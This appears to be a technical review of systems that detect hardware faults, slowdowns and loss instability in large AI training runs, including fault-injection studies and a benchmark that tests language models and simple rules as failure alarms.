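A memory error often stops the program on one machine, whose processor falls idle while the other machines wait at their usual load. A slowed link doesn't stop the program, so processor use stays normal while pause requests pile up. Normal levels also vary between jobs, so a GPU temperature of 70°C may be normal at a high clock speed and abnormal at a lower one.

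### Comparing machines with one another

Because the normal level shifts, Minder compares machines within the same job. Large-scale training divides the work evenly, so the machines' readings should look alike at any moment.

About every eight minutes, Minder fetches the last 15 minutes of readings, one per second from each machine. The readings cover processor use, several aspects of GPU activity, and network traffic. Each type of reading has its own small neural network, which compresses a short window (eight readings, for example) and then reconstructs it. The networks were trained mostly on data from healthy periods, so they smooth out ordinary jitter while a faulty machine's readings remain distinct.

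Minder then adds up the distances between each machine's compressed readings and every other machine's. The machine with the largest total becomes a suspect if its score passes a threshold. The window moves forward one reading at a time, and Minder raises an alarm only if the same machine remains the suspect for four minutes. If no machine qualifies, Minder moves to the next type of reading, in an order that starts with pause requests and CPU use. After an alarm, the cluster software replaces the machine, and the job resumes from a recent checkpoint.

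The team collected 150 faults from nine months of production, and engineers had confirmed the faulty machine in each case. It trained the networks on the first three months and tested on the rest. Minder reached a precision of 90.4% and a recall of 88.3%. Replacing the learned networks with a standard statistical distance lowered these figures to 78.8% and 76.7%. Removing the four-minute rule, which anyone can state, lowered them about as much, to 75.7% and 77.7%.

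The 3.6-second reaction time that Deng and colleagues report is how long Minder takes to fetch and process the data once it starts. With a four-minute rule and a check every eight minutes, an alarm would arrive roughly four to twelve minutes after the abnormal readings begin. Most abnormal periods last more than five minutes, so some alarms come before the job halts and others after. Either way, this is a clear improvement over several teams searching for half an hour.

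Minder's 90.4% precision may also be hard to match in daily use, because faults are much rarer there than in the test set. Minder checks each job about 180 times a day, but only about two faults occur.

Minder works poorly when many machines fail together. Restarting one network switch can take 32 machines offline, and the disturbance spreads through the job too fast for once-a-second readings to show. Such events make up less than 1% of cases, and the switches have their own alarm. Minder also misses some faults in optical cables, which it doesn't measure, and it sometimes flags machines that had a brief disturbance but didn't cause the halt. It runs on a separate server, so it doesn't slow the training job.

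### A rule to check or a machine to replace

A TrainCheck alarm gives a relation that should hold and the place where it failed, so an engineer can compare the two values, confirm that they differ and read the code that changed them. Minder identifies a machine, which the cluster can replace within minutes without anyone knowing what broke, though Deng and colleagues acknowledge that finding the root cause takes further work. Replacing the machine is usually enough if a cable or memory chip has failed, but it would not have fixed the BLOOM bug, which was in software that every machine ran. TrainCheck would probably miss a slow link, since the program still makes the right calls in the right order and the copies remain equal.

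Minder is also only partly opaque. Its neural networks help decide which machine to look at, and an engineer can't easily say why a network compressed a window of readings in a particular way. But they can check the result by plotting the suspect machine's raw CPU use next to that of its peers and seeing whether it differs from them for four minutes.

### Following a delay back to one GPU

An unusual reading can mislead when one machine's delay spreads to others. In a collective operation, a group of GPUs combines results, and none can finish until all have joined. If one GPU joins late, the operation appears long on the GPUs that waited for it and normal on the late one.

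*Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to locate the source of slow steps in Tencent's clusters. A step counts as irregular if it takes at least 1.1 times the recent average. In a job on 3,072 GPUs, 778 of 6,646 steps a day were irregular. On 8,192 GPUs, irregular steps wasted more than 32 hours in a month, and engineers usually needed over four hours to find a cause by hand. One cause was a new release of the network monitor, which scanned the communication ports so often that it competed with training for the processors and reduced throughput by about 17%.

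Holmes records only communication between GPUs. When a step is irregular, it uses a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to pick out the operations that took abnormally long. A search then follows those operations from GPU to GPU.

In one production case on 3,072 GPUs, Holmes started its search at GPU 0, where a transfer to another GPU had taken too long. It followed a chain of delayed transfers to GPU 2304, which had spent too long in a collective operation with 95 others. Within that group, only GPU 2572 recorded a normal duration, so the others had been waiting for it. GPU 2572 had been delayed in an earlier operation with three neighbours, where only GPU 2574 recorded a normal duration. GPU 2574 had no earlier delay, so it must have been computing slowly. The search read the logs of 106 GPUs. After repeating the analysis over hundreds of steps, Holmes recommended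 replacing GPU 2574.

An engineer can retrace every link in that chain from the recorded durations. The random forest is harder to check, but it decides only which operations count as abnormal. Holmes found the right device in 97.2% of cases with 2,048 GPUs and 88.2% with 8,192. The classifier needs a few hours of hand-labelled logs for each training run, and its limits need regular adjustment as the usual step time drifts.

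### Slow from the first step

A software change can slow a job from the start, without a sudden drop in speed or a single machine that behaves unusually. *Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 135 slowdowns among 3,047 jobs at Ant Group over three months, and 78 were of this persistent kind. Older jobs are a poor baseline for speed, because the model and the data may have changed too.

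Flare instead records selected functions at several levels of the software and measures how long each GPU operation waits between its launch and its start. The CPU normally launches operations well ahead of time, so they queue. Very short waits mean that the GPU has run out of queued work and is idle. Flare compares the distribution of waiting times with those of healthy past jobs on the same type of software and a similar number of GPUs. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the largest found between any two healthy jobs.

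In a job on 256 GPUs, the waits were too short although the speed looked normal. Flare's record of function calls showed that the cause was a timer a developer had left on by mistake. The timer kept making the processor wait for the GPU in order to get exact times. Switching it off raised the share of the GPUs' theoretical capacity in use from 41.4% to 42.5%. That gain is too small to notice among the ordinary fluctuations of a busy cluster, but it lasts for the whole job.

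Flare also sends each alarm to the team most likely to be able to fix it. Hardware faults go to operations, suspicious function calls go to the team that wrote the training script, and the rest go to the engineers who maintain the shared software. Joint work on recurring slowdowns fell by 63.5% in a one-week deployment.

In a test on 113 jobs, Flare reported 11 persistent slowdowns, and people confirmed nine of them. Cui and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 1.9%, but because most jobs were healthy, even that low rate made nearly one in five alarms false. One false alarm came from a model that trained on images of varying sizes, which gave the GPUs unequal work. The team could adjust the limits for such jobs because it understood what the measurement meant.

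The same records help when a job hangs. If one process has stopped during a calculation while the rest wait to communicate, that process is the likely cause. If all of them have stopped in the same communication, Flare reads a progress counter inside each GPU. For example, one pair of neighbours may be stuck at transfer 14 while the others have reached 16, which suggests a fault in the connection between those two. In trials on up to 16 GPUs, this took about five minutes at most, whereas testing every connection in a job with a thousand GPUs can take over half an hour.

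Tracing adds only 0.43% to the length of a training step for language models. The main drawback is that Flare needs healthy past jobs to compare with, and the team has to collect new ones after a major change of architecture. Flare reports suspected slowdowns but doesn't stop the job, because even with past data it's hard to be sure that a job is slower than it should be.

### Wrong numbers at normal speed

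A GPU that returns wrong results at its usual speed could go undetected by all four systems. Its power use and timing may match those of its peers, so Minder, Holmes and Flare would have nothing to flag. TrainCheck's rule about equal copies can also hold, because if the wrong number enters a gradient that the GPUs then average, every copy receives the same bad update.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, look for this silent data corruption during the run, drawing on 35 million GPU hours at ByteDance. They judge earlier methods either too resource-intensive or too inaccurate for training language models. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), also from ByteDance, reports that error-correcting memory and temperature protection miss some of these faults, which can depend on the particular training data. Its diagnostic system repeats the exact work and data that triggered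 the failure, because a general hardware test may never produce the inputs that make the chip fail. ByteDance dealt with 40 incidents this way. The replay can begin only once a fault is suspected and the part of the run to repeat is known.

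## Fault-injection tests: internal measurements that move before the loss

Engineers who deliberately introduce a fault into a training run know what it is and when it began, so they can check whether a measurement moved before the loss did. This is hard to establish from unexplained spikes in a production run. In *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They chose their measurements by asking what each critical part of the model should compute and where a malfunction would first appear.

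### Rounding errors that lean one way

The first fault concerns attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token uses information from the others. The model multiplies one token's activations by a matrix to get a query, and another token's by a second matrix to get a key. The pair's score is higher when the query and key match more closely.

Most large models now use flash attention, a program that computes these scores in the chip's fastest memory and never stores the full table. This saves time and memory, but to log the largest score, a common warning sign, engineers would have to modify the program or repeat the calculation.

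Flash attention often runs at low precision, where rounding errors usually cancel out. Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao found that in flash attention these errors can be biased in the same direction and push the weights in similar directions step after step. Over *n* errors, the total bias grows in proportion to *n*, while the random part grows only as √*n*. After 10,000 errors, the bias has grown 10,000-fold and the random part 100-fold. The fault should therefore show up in the accumulated change in the weights, even if no single step looks odd.

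Huang and colleagues measure that change over 500 steps:

Δ*W* = *W*ₜ − *W*ₜ₋₅₀₀

The subtraction removes the starting values and everything the model learned earlier, which would otherwise swamp the recent change. A standard calculation then splits Δ*W* into independent components, each with a strength σᵢ called its singular value. The update spectrum summarises how evenly the strength is spread:

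effective number of components = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

Four equally strong components give a value of 4. If one component holds 97% of the total and the other three hold 1% each, the value drops to about 1.2. Errors biased in one direction should lower the value, because they concentrate the updates in a few components.

The attention monitor applies the same formula to the change in the product of the query and key matrices, because attention scores depend on the two matrices only through that product. To illustrate with single numbers instead of matrices, if the query weight goes from 10 to 10.1 and the key weight from 5 to 5.05, the product rises by 1.005. Multiplying each weight's change by the other's old value and adding the results gives 1.0, and multiplying the two changes together gives the remaining 0.005. Huang and colleagues focus on the first, larger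 part, which tracks drift in what attention computes.

### Four thousand steps before the loss

To inject the fault, the team deleted bits from two quantities that flash attention uses to compute gradients. A computer stores each number in them as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Without the fraction, 1.9 becomes 1 and 3.9 becomes 2, so deleting bits always rounds towards zero. The most severe version kept no fraction bits, and milder versions kept one or two.

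In the harshest run, the update-spectrum measure was at 87% of its level in a healthy run by step 15,000. Stable rank, a cruder measure that compares total strength with the strength of the strongest component, was at 51%. The same two measures applied to the weights were still at 97% and 96%, and the size of the updates was 104% of normal. Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, was still improving. The loss began to rise near step 19,000.

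The attention monitor gave these readings:

| Fraction bits kept | Step of the reading | Spectrum below the healthy run by | Loss turned up near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | about 13% | step 19,000 |
| 1 | 35,000 | 25.8% | step 36,000 |
| 2 | 35,000 | 9.9% | no upturn reported |

In the two milder runs, the update spectrum of the query and key matrices was only 16.6% and 3.5% below normal at step 35,000, so the fault was easier to see in the attention monitor.

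An alarm threshold of 12% would separate the last row from the other two, but only because someone chose it after seeing all three. It is also unclear how to count the mildest run. Its 9.9% was an early warning if the loss would have risen later, but otherwise an alarm on it would have been false.

The length of the warning also depends on when a reader judges that two curves have separated. For a low-precision run that diverged around step 22,000, Huang and colleagues place the visible collapse of the update spectrum anywhere between steps 10,000 and 14,000. Their theory predicts that the updates will become concentrated, but not the step at which this becomes detectable.

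A more serious difficulty is that this measurement has to be compared with a healthy run. Healthy updates can also be concentrated in few components, so Huang and colleagues treat only a departure from the healthy curve as a sign of trouble. A developer training its largest model has no healthy run of the same model for comparison, and training one would double the cost. A smaller run would be a cheaper reference if its spectrum evolved in the same way.

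### A router that becomes too sure

The model in these tests is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a router with less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters selects a few experts to process each token.

For each token, the router gives every expert a probability. The router monitor computes the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which is highest when all experts are equally likely and zero when one expert has probability 1. Engineers more often count how many tokens each expert receives, but those counts can look normal while the entropy collapses. For example, if the router sends tokens to four experts in turn, each with probability near 1, the loads are perfectly balanced but the entropy is close to zero.

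A high learning rate can produce this collapse by enlarging the lead of whichever expert is already ahead. Small batches make the leads more erratic. At a learning rate of 0.01, entropy recovered from an early dip with batches of 384 sequences, but fell much lower later in training with batches of 96 or 24. Developers usually add a balancing term to the loss to spread tokens across experts. With this term, entropy in several runs dropped during the first 1,000 steps and then recovered, so an alarm triggered by the first drop would often be false. At a learning rate of 0.05, entropy stayed low even with the balancing term.

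Together, the monitors help locate a fault. At step 15,000 of the run with the harshest attention fault, the attention spectrum was 13% below normal, while router entropy was within 0.6% of normal. In the reverse test, at two low learning rates, switching the balancing term changed the router's entropy curve by about 16% and the attention curve by less than 2%.

Normal router entropy varies between models, however. On 64 test prompts, the routers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 94.4% of the maximum entropy, while those of a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 49.3%. Huang and colleagues do not settle whether DeepSeek's low figure comes from the model's design or arose by accident during training.

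### A limit that theory supplies

Curvature has an advantage over these spectra, because theory supplies its threshold. Take a loss with a single parameter θ, *L* = ½*c*θ². The curvature *c* is the rate at which the slope changes, and the slope itself is *c*θ. One step of gradient descent at learning rate *r* gives

θ_new = θ − *rc*θ = (1 − *rc*)θ

The parameter θ approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − *rc* lies between −1 and 1, so *c* must be below 2/*r*. At *r* = 0.01, the limit is 200. If *c* is 150, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it than before. If *c* is 210, each step multiplies θ by −1.1. After ten steps, θ is about 2.6 times as far from the minimum, and the loss is 6.7 times as high.

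The loss alone can't show how close training is to the stability limit. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a two-parameter example, *L* = ½(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². The loss is zero wherever *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, but the curvature across that valley is *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 at *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and about 225 at *w*₁ = 15, *w*₂ = 1/15. At a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200, so a small nudge at the second point would make the loss rise.

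Large language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can cause a spike even if the curvature of the loss never changes. As gradients shrink, the average shrinks too, and Adam takes larger steps relative to the gradient. The effective curvature, which includes this scaling, rises towards the limit. Once it crosses the limit, gradients start to grow, but the average responds slowly. In a test with one parameter, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782, and the loss spiked before the average began to rise at step 845.

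A real model has a different curvature in every direction, and the steepest direction may be one in which the parameters barely move. Bai and colleagues therefore use the curvature along the gradient:

*g*ᵀ*Hg* / ‖*g*‖²

Here *g* is the gradient and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, rescaled for Adam. Under a second-order approximation, a step of plain gradient descent raises the loss when this value exceeds 2/*r*.

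In a small network that spiked seven times, the largest curvature exceeded the limit at ten points, but spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient exceeded it too. In another small network, the largest curvature crossed the limit at step 179, and the curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, exactly when the spike began. The curvature along the gradient was therefore the more accurate signal, but it didn't provide the five steps of warning that the largest curvature did.

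Bai and colleagues also tested transformers. In one with about 10 million parameters, random variation between batches made the signal too noisy for precise prediction. They replaced each value with the smallest of the previous, current and next values, and the result matched all seven spikes. Because this calculation requires the value from the next step, it is more useful for explaining spikes than for forecasting them. In their largest model, which had 187 million parameters, they closely examined one representative spike and found that the curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit at the start of the spike.

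Bai and colleagues say the calculation is already demanding for models with well above 200 million parameters. A model with 375 billion is about 2,000 times as large as one with 200 million. Most of their tests also computed gradients over the whole training set, which is impractical for a large language model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* leaves open whether spikes in large runs come from crossing this limit.

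The theory is still useful. Bai and colleagues reduced the number of spikes by making Adam's average respond faster, which requires no alarm. They also found that gradients in some layers became unusually small before the spike in the 187-million-parameter model. An alarm triggered by a high gradient norm would miss this. The overall norm also gave little warning in *K2-Horizon*'s 375-billion-parameter run.

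### When every input pushes a layer the same way

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, propose a measurement that takes less compute. Every weight matrix amplifies one input direction more than any other. Spectral Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that direction and an input to the layer, so it runs from −1 to 1. Across a batch, a healthy layer should give both positive and negative values that average near zero, which provides a natural reference point. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the layer has stopped distinguishing between inputs. For a simplified network, the team derives that this imbalance makes the amplification grow with each step until training fails.

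The team reproduced two failures. The first was the flash attention problem, in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture. The average alignment in one attention matrix dropped below −0.2 by step 6,671, and the loss exploded around step 11,000. In a stable run, the alignment stayed near zero. For the second failure, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, at five times the learning rate of a stable run. The alignment reached about −0.2 by step 76, and the loss exploded around step 647.

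Qiu and colleagues argue that norms are late indicators of failure and that their values mean different things in different models. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, the most it can amplify an input, was 7.5 in a stable run of the first model but only about 2.5 before the second model failed. The spectral norm of the gradients was no more useful. It fell from 0.08 to 0.01 in the first failing run as the instability developed, and in the second model it stayed around 0.01 in both stable and unstable runs.

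This is good evidence against a universal threshold for norms, but weaker evidence for an alarm based on alignment. The team identified the faulty layer in the first model by an abnormal rise in its spectral norm, which became apparent around step 8,000. Only then did they look back and find that the layer's alignment had already shifted by about step 6,600. An engineer monitoring a live run would not know which layer to watch. Watching every matrix would create many more chances for false alarms, and two failing runs and two stable ones are too few to estimate how often they would occur.

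### Two programs that should agree

Reinforcement learning offers an unusual check because two programs load the same model parameters. A fast engine generates answers, and a separate training engine computes the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines give the same token slightly different probabilities because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models because a tiny difference can send a token to another expert.

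In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measure the mismatch between the training engine and the generating engine. For each token, they divide the training engine's probability by the generating engine's, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 give a ratio of 1.25. The mismatch is the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a training step, which is zero if the engines agree perfectly.

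They injected a fault while training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems. The fault multiplied the weight of tokens with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3 in the training objective. The mismatch grew in every case, and faster with larger multipliers. Early in these runs, it had risen noticeably while the gradient norm and the entropy of the model's token choices both looked normal. By the time training collapsed, all three were abnormal. Random weights that averaged 1 caused no such growth, so a consistent bias caused the problem here too.

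The mismatch has another advantage over token entropy, which can either fall or rise sharply as a run collapses. An early warning is more valuable here than in pre-training. Dong and colleagues report that returning to earlier checkpoints or changing the training data failed to prevent the collapse, whereas deeper rollbacks got *K2-Horizon* past its repeated spikes. But Dong and colleagues show the mismatch's early rise only as curves from the runs with injected faults, and they give neither an alarm threshold nor a lead time.

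Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of the mismatch. Numerical differences between the engines contributed a roughly constant amount in their runs. The rest grew when the generating engine kept old parameters as training continued. Dong and colleagues synchronised the parameters at every step and still saw the mismatch grow, but mainly in their mixture-of-experts model. It rose by 88% in that model and by 2% in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model over the same stretch. Li and colleagues' finding that the numerical part is constant may not carry over to mixtures of experts, because they tested only two small ordinary models for 40 steps.

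Li and colleagues do supply a threshold, which applies to the effective sample size. A common correction weights each token to compensate for the old parameters, and the effective sample size is the share of the batch that still counts after weighting. If a few tokens receive enormous weights, the share is small. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which the run with the common correction departed from normal training. The measurement therefore gave no advance warning, but there was a clear response to it, which is to copy the current parameters to the generating engine. This prevented collapses that a standard measure of the distance from normal training had failed to detect.

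### Who can act on the alarm

None of these tests establishes how many false alarms an engineer would face during a year of ordinary runs. *When Top-1 Fails* (2026), a larger trial of fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model), tested a warning called top-1 in runs of up to 200 steps. Its precision was zero, meaning every alarm was false, because it reacted to a harmless effect at the start of training. On 671 configurations from one family of models, the highest gradient norm so far was a more useful guide to which runs to inspect, although its threshold needed calibrating for each family. A plain norm can therefore work better than a new measurement that looks sound in theory when engineers have hundreds of similar runs to learn from.

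Computing time is a smaller obstacle for the attention monitor. A shortcut reduced the calculation for a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix from 3.6 seconds to 0.12 seconds on one processor. Four thousand such calculations would take that processor about eight minutes, and a large run could spread them over thousands of processors.

Acting on the alarm is the harder problem. Suppose the attention spectrum is 13% below its reference and router entropy is normal. A specialist in numerical precision would suspect the arithmetic in attention and could check by repeating some steps at higher precision. An engineer without that background would see one unfamiliar number falling while the loss, gradient norm and test scores all looked good, and would have to persuade colleagues to interrupt an expensive run because of it.

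Such an alarm is not opaque, because anyone with the saved weights can recompute the spectrum, and others can test the stated mechanism that links it to a cause. Learned classifiers usually lack such a mechanism. The alarm is still not a readable signal, because nobody has established the threshold and few people could name the likely cause. The diagnosis is also less certain than the tests suggest, because the team knew which fault it had injected, and some untested fault might narrow the attention updates in the same way. Unlike features that describe behaviour, a spectrum can't show whether the model has become more deceptive or more inclined to flatter.

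*Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a surge in the average length of a model's responses during reinforcement learning as an early sign of instability, and automatically adjusts the learning rate when one occurs. A non-specialist can understand this signal and open a few responses to see what fills them. A surge doesn't identify the cause, though, since a model may also write more because the problems have become harder.

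## TEA LEAVES: language models and simple rules as failure alarms

Runs that fail on their own are a harder and more realistic test for an alarm than runs with injected faults. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered public logs of failed runs and tested several alarms on them. Some were simple rules, such as a limit on the gradient norm. Others were language models that received the log along with the run's settings, description and code, and gave reasons for their alarms.

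### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

The failure tests are part of TEA LEAVES, a benchmark mainly about forecasting. It contains 682 real training runs: 150 each from pre-training, fine-tuning and RL, and 232 posted by 184 authors on Hugging Face's public model site. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run, usually condensed into ten averages, along with a description, excerpts of the training code, and settings such as the learning rate. It then predicts the loss or reward at eight later points, from 30% of the planned run to the end.

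Losses and rewards have different scales, so Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast's average error with that of a trivial forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If ρ is the ratio of the two errors, then

skill = 1 − (geometric mean of ρ over the runs)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and repeating the last value scores 0. In the worked example, the forecast's error is 0.05 on one run and 0.30 on another, while repeating the last value gives an error of 0.20 on both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. Adding up the raw errors would show an improvement of only 12.5%. The geometric mean stops a run with a large loss from dominating the score.

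On smooth loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65. The best curve fitter, LC-PFN, a small neural network trained on artificial learning curves, scored 0.62 without any information about the experiment. The gap was wider on noisy RL rewards, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and LC-PFN scored 0.13. On the public's runs, which often had sparse logs, the best score fell to 0.31.

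### Ranking runs shortly before they fail

Those scores come from runs that finished. For the failure tests, Zhao and colleagues searched the logs for a jump in the loss without recovery, a collapse of the reward, an invalid arithmetic result, or a sharp rise in the KL divergence. In RL, the KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The team found 358 failed runs, of which 171 had enough data before the failure. They drew 100 of these and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source.

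In the first test, each monitor received a stretch of log covering 10% of the planned run and rated how likely the run was to fail. In failed runs, the stretch ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the run before the failure (200, 500 or 1,000 steps in a run of 10,000). Each healthy partner's stretch covered the same part of its run. The team scored the ratings by AUROC.

| Monitor | AUROC 2% ahead | 5% ahead | 10% ahead |
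|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression on the main metric | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| NCPL, a predictor trained on past runs | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Boosted trees are a large set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Logistic regression adds up a few readings with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability, so an engineer can see how much each reading contributed.

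The language models and the boosted trees performed about equally well, and combining them didn't help much. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol's probability to the numerical statistics raised the AUROC by 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.037. The curve statistics already contained most of what the model found in the log, the settings and the code.

LC-PFN was nearly as good as the language models at forecasting loss curves, but it was no better than chance as a failure alarm. Its score for a run was the worst change it predicted over the next 10% of training. It was trained on curves that improve and then level off, so it probably had little basis for predicting a collapse. Accurate forecasts of healthy runs are therefore not good evidence that a monitor will detect failing ones.

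The useful evidence was in the recent part of the log. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.73 to 0.74 with the latest 10% of the log, but only 0.53 to 0.56 with the first 10% or with the settings alone. The kind of failure also mattered. The boosted trees predicted KL blow-ups no better than chance when the failure was more than 10% of the run's length away, while their score for reward collapses fell from 0.81 to 0.53 as the lead time grew.

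### A live test with a limit on false alarms

In the first test, the researchers chose each stretch of log by counting back from the failure, which an engineer watching a live run can't do. So in the second test, each monitor inspected every run at up to four points between 10% and 90% of its planned length, using everything logged so far. It could raise one alarm per run. The team set each monitor's threshold on runs from other sources, to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs.

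| Monitor | Failures caught (95% interval) | Median lead time | Training avoided per failing run | Training given up per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% (10–25) | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% (21–39) | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% (26–44) | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Boosted trees | 41% (32–51) | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% (14–30) | 6% | 4% | 16% |
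| Claude Opus 5 | 29% (21–38) | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% (27–46) | 9% | 7% | 15% |

The last three columns are percentages of a run's planned length. The final column shows how much training remained after a false alarm, averaged over all healthy runs, with runs that had no false alarm counted as zero. For the boosted trees, this average is 17%. They raised a false alarm on 20.5% of healthy runs, so on average a false alarm came with about 83% of the run remaining (0.17 ÷ 0.205).

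A monitor that raised alarms at random on 20% of runs would catch about 20% of the failures. The loss-spike rule and GPT-5.6 Luna were no better than that. The boosted trees clearly beat both, since the intervals don't overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol and logistic regression clearly beat the loss-spike rule.

The intervals do not establish an order among the boosted trees, GPT-5.6 Sol, logistic regression and the gradient-norm rule. There may still be real differences, and because all the monitors were tested on the same runs, a run-by-run comparison could detect one that the separate intervals don't show. But the 11-point gap between the gradient-norm rule and the boosted trees is weak evidence for giving up a rule that anyone can check. The gradient norm did better here than in *K2-Horizon*'s 375-billion-parameter run, where it rose only in the last ten steps before a spike, though a temporary spike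 is a different event from a failed run.

The boosted trees' long lead time also needs careful interpretation, because Zhao and colleagues trained them to predict failure at any later point in the run, but trained the logistic regression to predict failure within the next 10%. The trees therefore raised many alarms near the start, both true and false. An engineer who opened the log 60% of a run before the failure would probably see nothing wrong yet and would have to trust the alarm. The logistic regression gave less warning, but its false alarms lost half as much healthy training.

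If every alarm had permanently stopped its run, even the best monitor, the boosted trees, would have done more harm than good on these 300 runs. Its true alarms on the 100 failing runs would have avoided doomed training equal to 20 full runs (100 × 0.20), but its false alarms on the 200 healthy runs would have cut off healthy training equal to 34 full runs (200 × 0.17). The break-even failure rate, above which stopping runs on every alarm avoids more doomed training than it cuts off healthy training, is about 46% for the trees, 59% for the gradient-norm rule and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

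A false alarm does much less harm if it only pauses the run for inspection, because engineers can resume a healthy run from its checkpoint. They would still have to examine many false alarms. If 5% of runs fail, about one in ten of the trees' alarms would be real.

Zhao and colleagues call this difficulty the "neural halting problem", by loose analogy with the proof that no program can decide in general whether another program will ever stop. Their result covers logs of single numbers, such as the loss, the reward and the gradient norm, and is not a proof of impossibility. They suggest that the data, the model's outputs, the gradients and the checkpoints may give better warnings, and they cite the internal monitors of Huang and colleagues as one example.

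### Why the KL threshold is not a fair winner

One simple rule, a threshold on the KL divergence, did catch more failures than the boosted trees, at 51% (interval 42% to 61%). Zhao and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because they had used a KL criterion to label 38 of the 100 failures. For those runs, the rule used the same measurement that defined the failure, so it only had to trigger before the KL divergence reached the failing level.

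The other 62 failures are a fairer test. If the rule caught all 38 KL failures, it caught 13 of the other 62 (21%), no better than random alarms. If it missed some of the 38, it caught more than 13 of the others. The loss-spike rule has a similar but smaller advantage, since some of the failures were jumps in the loss, yet it caught only 17%.

The KL threshold can still be useful to a team that already treats high KL divergence as a failure. Setting a lower warning level gives the team more time, and everyone can see what the alarm means. But the threshold's result doesn't show that it can predict other kinds of failure, or that a run with high KL divergence would have produced a bad model.

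Defining failure by the outcome of the run reduces the problem, because the label is then not defined by the early gradient or weight readings used to predict it. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) counts a run as failed if its loss diverges numerically or if it finishes below an accuracy threshold set before any data was generated.

### What a fluent explanation is worth

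The language models had one apparent advantage over the boosted trees, since they could explain their alarms in words. Zhao and colleagues sorted the explanations for 90 alarms by the evidence they mentioned. The run's configuration, meaning settings such as the learning rate or batch size, came up in 77% of explanations for false alarms and 50% of those for correct early alarms. Explanations for correct early alarms more often mentioned the shape of the curve and the gradient norm.

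This fits the finding that the settings alone were almost useless for telling failing runs from healthy ones. Suppose the explanation given is that a high learning rate can make training diverge. That is true, and the engineer can confirm that the learning rate is high, but many healthy runs also have high learning rates, so the check does little to show whether this run will fail. A claim that the gradient norm has doubled over the last few hundred steps is easier to use because it describes something that happened in this run.

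The kind of evidence an alarm's explanation mentions is therefore useful to the engineer, but only a little. Suppose again that 5% of runs fail, and that GPT-5.6 Sol catches 36% of them and raises a false alarm on 20% of the healthy ones. About 9% of its alarms would then be real. If the shares above apply to it, about 6% of the alarms whose explanation mentions the configuration would be real, compared with about 17% of the others. An engineer could sensibly check the others first, but most of them would still be false. The gap between 77% and 50% is also uncertain because there were only 90 alarms. If half of those alarms were false, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 46 percentage points.

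An explanation may also fail to describe what produced the alarm. In the forecasting part of the benchmark, when the researchers replaced a run's settings, description and code with those of a different run from the same source, the average error of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed. The models evidently used the text mainly to recognise what kind of run it was. If the same is true of their alarms, an explanation that cites a particular setting may sound plausible even though that setting had little effect on the judgement.

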